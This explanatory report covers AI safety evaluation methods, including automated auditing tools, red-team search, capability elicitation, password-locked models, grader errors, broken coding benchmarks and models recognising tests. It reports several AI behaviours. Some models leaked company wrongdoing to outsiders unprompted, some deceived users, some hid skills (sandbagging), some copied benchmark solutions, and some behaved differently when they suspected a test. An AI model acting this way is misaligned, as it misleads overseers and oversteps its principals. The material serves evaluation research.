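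In a pilot, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models, with five different models as auditors and the same five as judges. Each target went through 555 conversations and received 2,775 scores. Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 were roughly tied as the safest, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 had the highest scores for deceiving users. The average scores are useful for comparing models but mean little in absolute terms. Only a minority of the seed instructions try to bring out any given behaviour, so adding or removing a few would change every model's average.

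When Anthropic compared the judges, GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than the other judges did. Two scorings of the same transcript by the same judge typically had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was the auditor, it confused its own role with the target's in about 10% of conversations, which made those conversations invalid as tests. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the judge in the current version also scores the audit itself and flags conversations in which the auditor ran no valid scenario or got stuck in a loop.

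Striking transcripts need follow-up. In one set of simulated companies, some target models found wrongdoing in the files and reported it to outsiders without asking anyone. The researchers read the transcripts, identified four factors that might matter, and varied each separately. Models reported wrongdoing more often when they were working autonomously and when the company's leaders were involved in it. But some also reported a company for pouring clean water into the ocean, although the files said it was harmless. Part of the behaviour was therefore a response to what looked like a story about a cover-up, so its frequency in the simulation is a poor guide to how often it would happen at a real company.

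The auditor's style can also reveal that the target is being tested. The simulated users wrote the word "curious" 233 times as often as people in a large collection of real chats, and asked 5.8 times as many questions per message. To make the simulations more convincing, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a second model that reads each of the auditor's moves and sends back implausible ones for rewriting. The researchers also rewrote the seed instructions, and the updated library has 181 of them. On Claude models, the two changes together produced a median drop of 47.3% in the rate at which targets said they were in a test. That rate excludes targets that recognise the test without mentioning it. The changes also placed the opportunities for misbehaviour later and among more routine material, and some targets never noticed them.

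*Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave Petri to Meridian Labs, an independent non-profit, in May 2026. Anthropic wanted other companies to see the results as neutral, which matters because Petri compares Anthropic's models with its competitors'. The third version, released with the handover, has an add-on called Dish, which Meridian Labs built with the red team of the UK's AI Security Institute. Dish runs the target model in its real scaffold, with the same instructions and tools, so there are fewer invented details for the target to notice. One method from Anthropic measures the realism of tests by showing a judge model a test transcript beside a real one and scoring how often it mistakes the test for the real one.

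Petri is suited to finding which behaviours occur. Its companion tool, *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), measures how often one chosen behaviour appears across many situations. It works in four stages. A model studies the researcher's description of the behaviour, a model writes scenarios that might bring it out, a model plays the user and the tools in each scenario, and a judge scores the results. The main output is the *elicitation rate*, the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10 for the behaviour. The researchers tested 16 models on four behaviours, including sabotage on instruction and encouragement of a user's delusions, and ran three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour.

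To check whether Bloom measures what it should, the researchers gave models secret instructions to behave in ten odd ways, such as becoming more and more cheerful, and compared them with the same models without the instructions. Bloom distinguished the two in nine of the ten cases. The tenth was self-promotion, which the unaltered model already did about as often. On 40 transcripts that people had also scored, the scores from the best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a correlation of 0.86 with the human scores. The researchers had refined the judging instructions on Claude models, so that figure may not carry over to other judges.

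The elicitation rate is measured over Bloom's scenarios and can change considerably with the tool's settings. When GPT-5 replaced Claude Opus 4.1 in the role of the user, the gap between the cheerful model and the normal one shrank from about six points to one. Changing how much the testing model reasoned before acting also changed how several Claude models ranked on bias in their own favour, although Sonnet 4.5 stayed the least biased. Gupta and colleagues therefore ask users to publish the configuration file with every result.

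Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, trains its investigator agents to search instead of relying on written instructions. The agents learn to write prompts that bring out a behaviour the researcher has chosen, and further rounds of training favour prompts that differ from earlier ones.

### When a search keeps finding the same failure

Transluce's extra rounds address a weakness that every search in this section shares. A search that rewards success will return to wherever it last succeeded. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) reports that attacking models given several rounds tended to abandon topics where attacks rarely worked and move to easier ones. The success rate rises, but topics where the target is strong, or where its failures are rare, get fewer and fewer tests.

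The number of conversations in a test can overstate how much independent evidence it provides. In Bloom, a diversity setting of 0.2 with 50 conversations produces ten distinct scenarios and four variations on each. If results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, and the 50 conversations provide about as much information as 17 independent ones.

Ecologists have a similar problem when they trap insects and want to know how many of the species they have yet to see. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, answers part of the question. Marcel Böhme brought it into software testing by treating each test as a catch and each new program behaviour as a species. For red teaming, let n be the number of recorded failures and f₁ the number of kinds that occur exactly once in the record. Then

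chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n

The pharmacy's testers recorded 200 failures. If 12 kinds occur only once, the estimated chance that the next failure is of a new kind is 12/200, or 6%. If we remove each failure in turn, its kind will be missing from the other 199 in exactly 12 cases, one for each kind that occurs once. In those cases, the removed failure would have been new to a team that had seen all the others.

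The 6% is the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. The team recorded 200 failures in 4,000 attempts, so the chance that the next attempt will uncover a new kind is about 12/4,000, or 0.3%. A manager deciding whether to pay for another thousand attempts can expect about three new kinds, or slightly fewer, because each discovery leaves less to find.

The estimate assumes that the failures are independent draws from a source that does not change. Red-teamers break this assumption when they try variations on a failure they have found. The repeats enlarge n and make the search look more complete than it is. The team can correct for much of this by counting lines of attack instead of individual failures. If the 200 failures came from 60 separate lines, and 15 kinds of failure each turned up in only one line, the chance that a new successful line reveals a new kind is about 15/60,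 or 25%, four times the first figure.

The estimate also depends on how the team sorts its failures. If the pharmacy sorted the same record by medicine instead of by cause, it might have 50 kinds that occur once, and the estimate would be 25%. The team should therefore choose the sorting rule before it calculates anything, and use the same rule when it compares two searches.

A low estimate, like a search that finds no failures, applies only to the inputs the search could reach. It also doesn't show how many kinds of failure were missed or how dangerous they are. The 6% could be one fairly common kind that the testers missed, or hundreds of very rare ones. When the estimate falls close to zero while failures keep coming in, as it would for a generator that has settled on a single pattern, more attempts of the same sort will teach the team almost nothing. The team then has to bring in different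 testers, languages, tools or seed instructions, and start a new count for the new search.

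## Capability evaluations as a search for a model's best performance

In a capability evaluation, the rare event is a success. If a model repairs a faulty program once, and could not have done it by guessing, it has the capability under the conditions of that test. Fifty failures are weaker evidence, because the model may lack the skill or may have had confusing instructions, a broken tool or too little time.

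Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it would do so with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not supply the capability itself. Asking a model to translate French like a professional is reasonable, but pasting a French-English dictionary into the prompt is not. An evaluator can prove possession with one prompt that works, but proving that a model lacks the capability is much harder because an untried prompt might work. Elicitation is the search for better performance through prompts, tools, larger budgets and further training.

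### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

A prompt's wording can unintentionally lower a model's performance. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025), the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) advises evaluators to fix obvious failures and try every prompting technique that might help, such as asking the model to reason step by step.

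A model on its own only produces text. A scaffold lets it run commands, read the results and decide what to do next. METR (2024), a non-profit laboratory that tests AI agents, measured how much additional training and scaffolding improved the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy tasks, such as repairing a faulty server. METR had not used any of these tasks while building its agents. In a simple scaffold with two tools, the raw model solved 5% of the tasks, and the version that OpenAI trained further and released in June 2023 solved 30%. METR then added tools for browsing and editing files, and had the model propose eight actions at every step so that a second model could pick the best. The success rate rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

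Two open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same model, which suggests that an evaluator can easily lower a score by accident. METR warned that its numbers were rough. It had picked some groups of tasks because a similar agent could solve at least a few of them, which may exaggerate the differences between agents. It had also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model.

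Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gives a larger estimate of the possible gains in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. It reports that some improvements made after training are worth 5 to 20 times more training compute and cost less than 1% as much. METR's experiment suggests that much of the gain comes from competent training in following instructions and using tools, leaving less for the evaluator to find afterwards. METR's newer *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) is consistent with this. A researcher ran Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 in their developers' own coding scaffolds and measured the length of task, in human working time, that each model could complete with a 50% success rate. Neither developer's scaffold seemed to beat METR's default ones, which include a simple loop in which the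 model acts, looks at the result and acts again.

### Repeated attempts

The chance that a model succeeds at least once in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The same formula gives the chance of finding at least one failure in a batch of tests. A model that solves a task in 5% of attempts has about a 40% chance of solving it at least once in ten, and would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance. Ten failures in a row are therefore weak evidence that a model cannot do something, since even a model that succeeds in 26% of attempts has about a 5% chance of failing ten times in a row.

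Best-of-ten is the right measure when the user can recognise a success and is not much harmed by the failed attempts. A programmer with a good set of automatic tests can ask for ten repairs and keep one that passes. A pharmacy customer who asks about a dose gets one answer and can't tell whether it is right, so the single-attempt success rate is the right measure. The single-attempt rate also matters for an intruder whose first failed attempt would alert the victim.

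The test must also be hard to pass by luck. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random has a 94% chance of picking the right answer at least once in ten attempts, and only someone who already knows the answer can tell which attempts were right.

An average success rate cannot be used in the formula, because some tasks are much harder than others. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a test of very hard mathematics, the 2025 model GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of 48 problems in each of two runs. If every problem had a 12.5% chance of being solved, the model would be expected to solve about 11 different problems across the two runs. It solved 8, because it solved four of the same problems both times. Extra attempts help only with problems that a model solves some of the time.

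### Time and token limits

METR gave its GPT-4 agents 500,000 tokens per task (a token is a word or part of one), aiming for at least ten times what an efficient solution would need. Performance had levelled off by that limit. If a model is still solving more tasks as it nears the limit, its score depends on where the evaluator set it.

For example, Epoch AI's newest mathematics benchmark, described in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), consists of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised and that nobody had settled by August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass. Each model had one attempt per problem, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68. Four other models,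 including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none.

Epoch AI also made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and varying agent set-ups. Across all attempts, including the official run, Astra solved five:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
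| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The fixed budget was enough for problems 74 and 126 every time. Every solution to the other three cost more than $300, so the official limit would have ruled them all out, however many attempts the researchers made. If one success in three is close to the true rate for problems 548 and 571, they would also have gone unsolved most of the time under the official rule of one attempt, even with unlimited money.

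In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI reports that all the attempts cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run. Epoch AI keeps Astra's score at 3% because the extra attempts varied in budget, set-up and number. It reported them because any solution is interesting to mathematicians, and because repeats show how much the outcome varies.

The unsolved problems are harder to interpret. Astra attempted 56 of the other 63 between two and five times each and solved none. If it could solve a problem in half its attempts, it would still fail the first two a quarter of the time. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026), the benchmark's web page, lists solutions to 17 of the 68 problems as of 29 October 2026, many of them from a collection of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. This does not show that Astra would have found those solutions with more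 money, since the list includes work by people and possibly other models.

The fixed budget also needed a correction, because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices and the researchers had charged it at the rates of GPT-5.6 Sol. Attempts that ran out of money had actually used $545 to $572. When the true prices came out, the researchers recalculated every cost and removed a disproof of problem 1 that had cost $405. They could not correct for the effect of the wrong figures shown to Astra during the attempts. Its budget tool showed about $160 when it had actually spent $300, and it might have paced itself differently if the tool had shown the true figure.

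### Fine-tuning and versions without safeguards

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on examples of the task. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) recommends at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools, because a model can fail a task just because it formats a command incorrectly.

Safeguards can also make a model look less capable than it is. When a model fails a task because it refuses on ethical grounds, METR does not take the failure as evidence of low skill, since a small amount of fine-tuning would probably remove the refusal. Greenblatt and colleagues similarly argue that many techniques for safety training and unlearning (training meant to delete dangerous knowledge) only hide a capability that other people can still bring out. Evaluators who want to know what a thief could do with a stolen model therefore need to test a version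 without refusal training and filters, though the results will not describe the product that ordinary customers use.

### Recovering a skill that researchers have hidden

Evaluators cannot easily check whether their elicitation works, because nobody knows what an ordinary model can do at its best. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by building models with a known hidden skill. They trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. For example, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters learned to imitate the coding of one with about a billion. They then tried to recover the skill by fine-tuning the models without the password.

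On tasks that call for long answers, such as writing code, one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. A multiple-choice exam took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the number. When they came from a mediocre model, performance often stayed far below the hidden level however many the researchers used. This weakens the conclusions of tests such as Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The limitation will matter more if models acquire skills that no human expert can demonstrate.

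Evaluators who can recognise a good answer but not produce one can use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct answers. This recovered most of the hidden skill in coding. It did poorly in mathematics when the locked model was imitating a very weak one, because the model almost never got a problem right and there was little to reward. Uesato and colleagues had the same trouble with their humanoid, which fell too rarely to show which poses were dangerous.

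To the researchers' surprise, training on questions from one subject also often restored the hidden skill in others, even when each subject had its own password. But they had put the skill there recently and on purpose, so it may be easier to recover than a natural one. In a small experiment with models that had never behaved any other way, recovering the skill took two to four times as much data.

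Later studies used other models with hidden skills, partly because people have often found unsuspected capabilities in models, sometimes long after release, as *The Elicitation Game* (ICML 2025) points out. Training was again effective in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), but the study had only ten models and one team of auditors, too few to estimate how often the method works. The paper also warns that a skill may be harder to recover from a model whose own goals or reasoning lead it to underperform deliberately.

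*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) raises a more basic objection to the experiments with locked models. If simple prompting or a little training brings the skill back, this shows that the skill was poorly hidden, not that the method would work on a stronger model. The researchers therefore built models in stages, one to resist prompting and another to resist further training. Such models must still have the skill, or auditors will have nothing to recover.

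### When choosing the best result overstates performance

Elicitation can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 scaffolds on the same 50 tasks, and the model has a 30% chance of solving each task with any scaffold. The score for one scaffold has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, and the highest of 20 independent scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value. The best score will therefore be about 42% on average. In practice, the scaffolds would tend to fail on the same difficult tasks, which would narrow the spread, but the best score would still be too high on average.

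The remedy is to choose the scaffold on one set of tasks and measure it on a separate set. In the example, the winner would average 30% on 50 new tasks. METR calls the two sets the development set and the test set, and treats a much higher score on the development set as a sign of overfitting, in which improvements suit the particular tasks rather than the skill being tested. For instance, an engineer might add instructions to the browsing tool for one badly built website that a development task uses. When METR suspects overfitting, it suggests also trying an agent less adapted to the development tasks, which may do better on the test set.

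Keeping tasks secret also protects against developers seeing the questions beforehand. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems with their solutions, so Epoch AI holds back the other 20.

How much selection matters depends on the claim. Astra's proof of problem 571 is valid no matter how many agent set-ups Epoch AI tried first, because Lean checked it. But if Epoch AI reported 5 of 68 as Astra's success rate, it would be treating the best result from several attempts, set-ups and budgets as if it came from one.

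NAAIMES, a network of governments that includes the UK and the US, warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that evaluators may miss a capability that a model does not show by default, or overfit while trying to bring it out. It recommends scoring all models the same way when comparing them, but letting the prompts differ if the aim is to measure each model's best performance.

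### Ruling a capability out

The case for saying that a model lacks a capability rests on how hard the evaluators tried and what happened when it failed. METR's guidelines ask them to read the record of each failed attempt and sort the failures by cause:

- *Spurious failures* have an easy fix that would work on almost any task, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions. Evaluators fix these, even on the test tasks, or count the attempt as a success.
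- *Real failures* have no obvious fix, such as misunderstanding a difficult technical idea. Evaluators try to fix them on the development tasks, and any that remain on the test tasks count against the model.
- *Tradeoffs* have an easy fix that might do harm elsewhere. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, for example, but telling it to hurry could cause mistakes on other tasks. Evaluators can treat these as spurious, or fix the most important ones during development and accept what remains.

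Evaluators keep working on the development tasks until no spurious failures remain and they have dealt with either every major cause of failure or the five most important. If the model still fails at easy tasks, weak elicitation is a likely explanation. METR also suggests, but does not require, running the whole procedure on a password-locked model to see whether it finds the model's hidden skill.

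METR's (2024) companion protocol treats elicitation as sufficient if another team could not "rapidly and predictably" improve the model's score on the test tasks. Evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and ideally another team then tries to do so. Evaluators do not have to prove that no strategy would work, because a team that tried a hundred might find one that does.

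The protocol also recommends a computing budget of at least twice what human labour on the task would cost. If a safety decision requires 95% confidence that the model is below some threshold, the evaluators rerun all the tasks until the confidence interval lies wholly below it, with a correction for stopping when the result looks good. If they cannot achieve this, they treat the model as above the threshold. They also add a safety margin for improvements that people may make after the test. METR described the elicitation guidelines as informed guesses, because it had not yet carried out a full evaluation with them.

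People outside an evaluation team sometimes find a capability before the team does. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that two people outside the institute were the first to get a solution to one of its open mathematics problems, using GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI then reproduced the result in its own scaffold, where three other models could also solve the problem at least some of the time.

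Under UK AISI's protocol, evaluators set a baseline, run a pilot study, keep the training and test data separate, and report attempts that did not help. The protocol does not specify a score or budget at which elicitation is sufficient. Instead, UK AISI uses elicitation to model particular attackers, who differ in their skill with these techniques, knowledge of the subject and access to computing. An evaluator might rule out a capability for a novice with a chat window but not for a well-funded team of specialists.

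Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that an evaluation's conclusion can become outdated because scaffolds and training methods may improve radically after the test, which is a particular problem for models that anyone can download. The paper also notes that fine-tuning could miss a capability because the model may do better with strategies unlike those in human demonstrations, or may need far more examples than the evaluators have.

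When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it combined test results with other evidence. It read the model's reasoning, relied on OpenAI's statements about how the company trained the model and elicited its skills, and projected the trend in task length six months ahead under aggressive assumptions. METR concluded that, if trends held, the risk from further development would be low for the threats it considered, but it could not rule out a break in the trend from an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing.

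## Checking that a reported failure is real

A search for failures produces candidates, which are answers or actions that a grader has flagged. Some of the flags will be wrong. Before a developer repairs the system or anyone counts the failures, evaluators need to rerun each candidate, have people judge it, cut the input down to the part that produces the flagged behavior, consider whether the situation could arise in use, and check the test for faults. A surprising success in a capability evaluation needs the same checks.

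### From a flag to a confirmed failure

Suppose a model grader flags a 40-message conversation in which the pharmacy's assistant tells a parent to give a child more than twice the leaflet's maximum dose. The team regenerates the assistant's last answer 50 times with the same model version, instructions and settings. If 5 of the 50 answers contain the overdose, the per-query failure probability is about 10%. The original answer should not count towards that figure, because the team picked the conversation for having failed. If none of the 50 answers contained it, the result would still be consistent with a per-query failure probability of nearly 6%.

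Two pharmacists then read the answers separately, with some harmless ones mixed in, without knowing the grader's decisions. They need a written definition of an overdose. In the study by Ganguli and colleagues, crowdworkers and reviewers had no definition of harm and often disagreed.

To find the cause, the team deletes part of the conversation, reruns it, and keeps the deletion if the assistant still fails. Programmers shorten crash reports in the same way, but the process is slower with a language model because one good answer is weak evidence that the deletion removed the cause. If the assistant failed 10% of the time before the deletion, the team needs 29 good answers in a row to conclude with 95% confidence that the deletion made a difference. Deleting half the conversation at a time avoids many of these runs. For example, the team might be left with two messages, in which the parent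 gives the child's weight in pounds and asks about a syrup, and find that the assistant had read the pounds as kilograms.

The short version makes it easier to judge whether the failure could arise in use. Many parents weigh their children in pounds, so this one could. If the failure had needed a page of random characters, no ordinary customer would cause it, and it would matter only if the threat model included someone trying to break the assistant.

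The test may also be wrong. For example, the grader may have had the leaflet for a stronger version of the syrup, in which case the assistant's dose could have been correct.

### Why most flags of a rare failure can be false

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant gives 1,000,000 answers and 0.01% of them are failures. The grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of good answers.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
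|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good answers | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |

Of about 1,090 flags, only 90 (8%) are real failures. The grader grades about 99.9% of all answers correctly, but good answers outnumber failures by 10,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate on good answers produces more false flags than real ones.

The flagged share of all answers is therefore a poor estimate of the failure rate. It is 0.109% in the example, about eleven times too high. It consists of the failures that the grader catches and the good answers that it wrongly flags:

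flagged share = detection rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this is (0.10899% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), which gives the correct rate of 0.01%. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model graders, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it because a raw score mixes the evaluated model's performance with the grader's errors.

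The correction works only if the evaluator knows the false-alarm rate very precisely. If the evaluator believes it is 0.09% when it is 0.1%, the formula gives a true rate of 0.021%, more than double the right answer. If the evaluator believes it is 0.11%, the formula gives a negative rate.

Measuring the false-alarm rate that precisely takes a very large sample of answers that people have confirmed to be good. With 1,000 such answers, there is a 37% chance that the grader flags none of them. The evaluator would then assume a false-alarm rate of zero and estimate the true failure rate at 0.12%, which is twelve times too high. There is a 26% chance that the grader flags two or more, which makes the estimate negative. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within 0.01 percentage points takes about 380,000 good answers, and the estimated failure rate could still fall anywhere from zero to about double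 the true rate.

Having people read the flags takes much less work. If they read all 1,090 and find the 90 real failures, the evaluator can divide by the 90% detection rate and get 100 without using the false-alarm rate. An error in the detection rate changes the estimate less than an error in the false-alarm rate would. If the detection rate were really 80%, there would be about 112 failures instead of 100. The readers still have to be careful, because wrongly confirming 1% of the false flags would add 10 failures to the 90. The detection rate also has to come from failures the team already knows about, which may be easier to spot than the ones the grader misses.

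The correction needs less precision for common failures, but a weak grader can still make it unreliable. The formula divides by the gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, so a grader that catches 60% of failures and wrongly flags 40% of good answers multiplies any error in the flagged share by five. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes another problem that affects comparisons between models. Evaluators often measure a grader's error rates once and apply them to every model. If those rates differ between models, the corrected scores can be biased in a way that distorts the comparison.

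### How accurate model graders are

Several recent checks found model graders about as reliable as people. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with each of two human annotators on 95% to 96% of 100 examples, and the annotators agreed with each other on 97%. The grader's task was easier than most because it compared each answer with a written summary of the unsafe answer to look for. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), model graders scored the severity of harm in models' reasoning on 80 examples. They matched a person's score exactly 84.7% of the time, while two people matched each other 80.9% of the time.

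An agreement figure doesn't show which kind of mistake the grader makes. For *SARSteer* (2025), annotators labelled 500 answers from audio models without seeing the grader's verdicts, and the grader agreed with them on 90.8%. It missed only 3 of 186 unsafe answers but wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones (13.7%), mostly because the topic sounded dangerous. About 81% of its flags were correct because more than a third of the answers were unsafe. With the same error rates and a true failure rate of 0.01%, fewer than one flag in a thousand would be real. The grader would presumably flag a smaller share of safe answers in ordinary conversations, which seldom touch on dangerous topics, but its false-positive rate would have to fall more than a hundredfold to reach the 0.1% in the pharmacy example.

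Graders do worse on borderline cases. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) checked its graders on prompts where two similar models had received different verdicts. Guessing would have given 50% agreement. The researchers agreed with the grader on 91% of 80 answers when it judged whether an answer was unsafe, and on 79% of 104 when it judged whether a model had refused a harmless request.

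Adversarial search also changes the answers a grader has to judge. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers used five attack methods on four open models and had people label 6,642 answers that a model grader had flagged as harmful. People judged only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful, although the paper's text prints 78% next to this count. The researchers then tested four specialised safety graders on a set of answers that was half harmful and half harmless. On average, these graders did only slightly better than a coin toss.

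That result overstates how bad the graders are in general. People labelled only answers that another grader had already flagged, so the set left out the plain refusals that almost any grader gets right. It is still a fair test of whether another model can sort flagged answers. Having several graders vote did not help much. On some kinds of request, the four graders agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

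The more attempts a search makes, the more harmless answers the grader is likely to flag by mistake. One of the five methods tried up to 10,000 variations of a request. If the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers, 10,000 of them would produce about ten false flags, and an evaluator who stops at the first would report a failure that never happened. In one comparison, this method had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false flags and the lowest afterward. They recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

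Graders can also miss failures because of an answer's style. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that changing only the style of answers raised by up to 24 percentage points the share of harmful ones that a grader missed. When they deliberately altered answers to mislead the graders, some graders passed every harmful one. A developer whose model writes in an unusual style could therefore record few failures and wrongly conclude that the model is safe. Evaluators can guard against this by measuring the grader's errors on a sample of the answers it will grade, from the same model and search.

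### When the test is at fault

SWE-bench Pro is a benchmark of programming tasks that many developers have used to compare models. Each task comes from the history of a real software project and requires the model to write a feature that passes a set of tests without breaking what already worked. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for an older benchmark with faulty tasks. Over eight months, the pass rate of leading models on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

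OpenAI then audited the replacement and withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how the audit worked:

1. An automated filter read each task's instructions, its tests and several models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.
2. AI agents investigated each flagged task inside a working copy of the project, where they could run the tests and see how models had failed. OpenAI repeated this several times per task, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
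3. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task. They formed their own opinion before they saw the filter's analysis, and they found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two results. Some tests were too strict and rejected working code for not matching details that the instructions never mentioned. Some instructions left out requirements that nobody could reasonably have guessed, and some pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers chose this last fault as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents chose it in 4.1%.

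Both reviews covered only the 286 flagged tasks, so neither could find faults in the other 445. An independent audit of the whole set, described in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable because they were ambiguous or their tests were too narrow. That range is lower than OpenAI's, but it does not seem to include tasks whose tests were too lenient.

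Faulty tests make a model look worse than it is if they are too strict, or better if they are too lenient. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of them must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may be incomplete solutions that the tests accepted, and others may be memorized or copied. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied the solutions from the projects' change histories.

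### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make a test misleading even when the grader is correct and the tasks are sound. To measure whether models can recognise tests, Needham and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models to say which were which (described in *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

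Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts, and found scores between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of three companies scored higher than its predecessors. They also found two problems with the method. First, a fixed set of questions, such as "was this conversation an evaluation?", suited some models better than others and lowered scores by up to 0.08, so they chose questions separately for each model. Second, how realistic a conversation seemed depended on which model had written the replies. All the models they tested rated conversations with Claude models as more like real use, and having a new model rewrite the last replies of a real conversation did not remove the effect.

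These scores show what models can do when asked. A model that can identify a test on request may work without ever considering whether it is being tested. Evaluators can also search the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model may notice and not mention it. Li and colleagues treat a model's performance when asked as an upper bound on its awareness, and its spontaneous remarks give a lower bound. UK AISI measures both. It adds in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) that some suspicion may be unavoidable, because companies probably do not yet give models the dangerous tasks it needs to simulate.

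Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in April 2026, gives two sets of figures for how often the Muse Spark model spontaneously said it suspected a test. The summary gives 19.8% of runs on public benchmarks and 2.0% on Meta's internal ones, while the detailed section gives 17.6% and 1.0%. The average over the six public tests in the detailed table is 17.6%, and it rises to 19.8% without IHEval, a test of how models handle conflicting instructions, so the summary probably used a different set of tests.

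By either pair of figures, Muse Spark voiced suspicion about ten times as often on public tests as on internal ones, or more. Meta suggests that the model may have read about the public tests during training, or that the internal ones were more realistic. The subject of the tests also matters. Two versions of DeceptionBench, which tests whether a model will deceive, had suspicion rates of almost 36%, and without them the public average is about 8.6%. Meta's internal tests covered flattery and users' intentions, subjects that may look less like tests.

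Meta also compared runs in which the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested with runs in which it did not. The results differed significantly in 3 of 20 evaluations, and the model did better in all three when it voiced suspicion. For example, it declined to answer an unanswerable question more than 80% of the time, compared with under 60% otherwise. Suspicion may not have caused the improvement, because an obvious trick question could make a model both suspect a test and spot the trick. Meta found no voiced suspicion in its tests of dangerous capabilities, and it calls the analysis preliminary.

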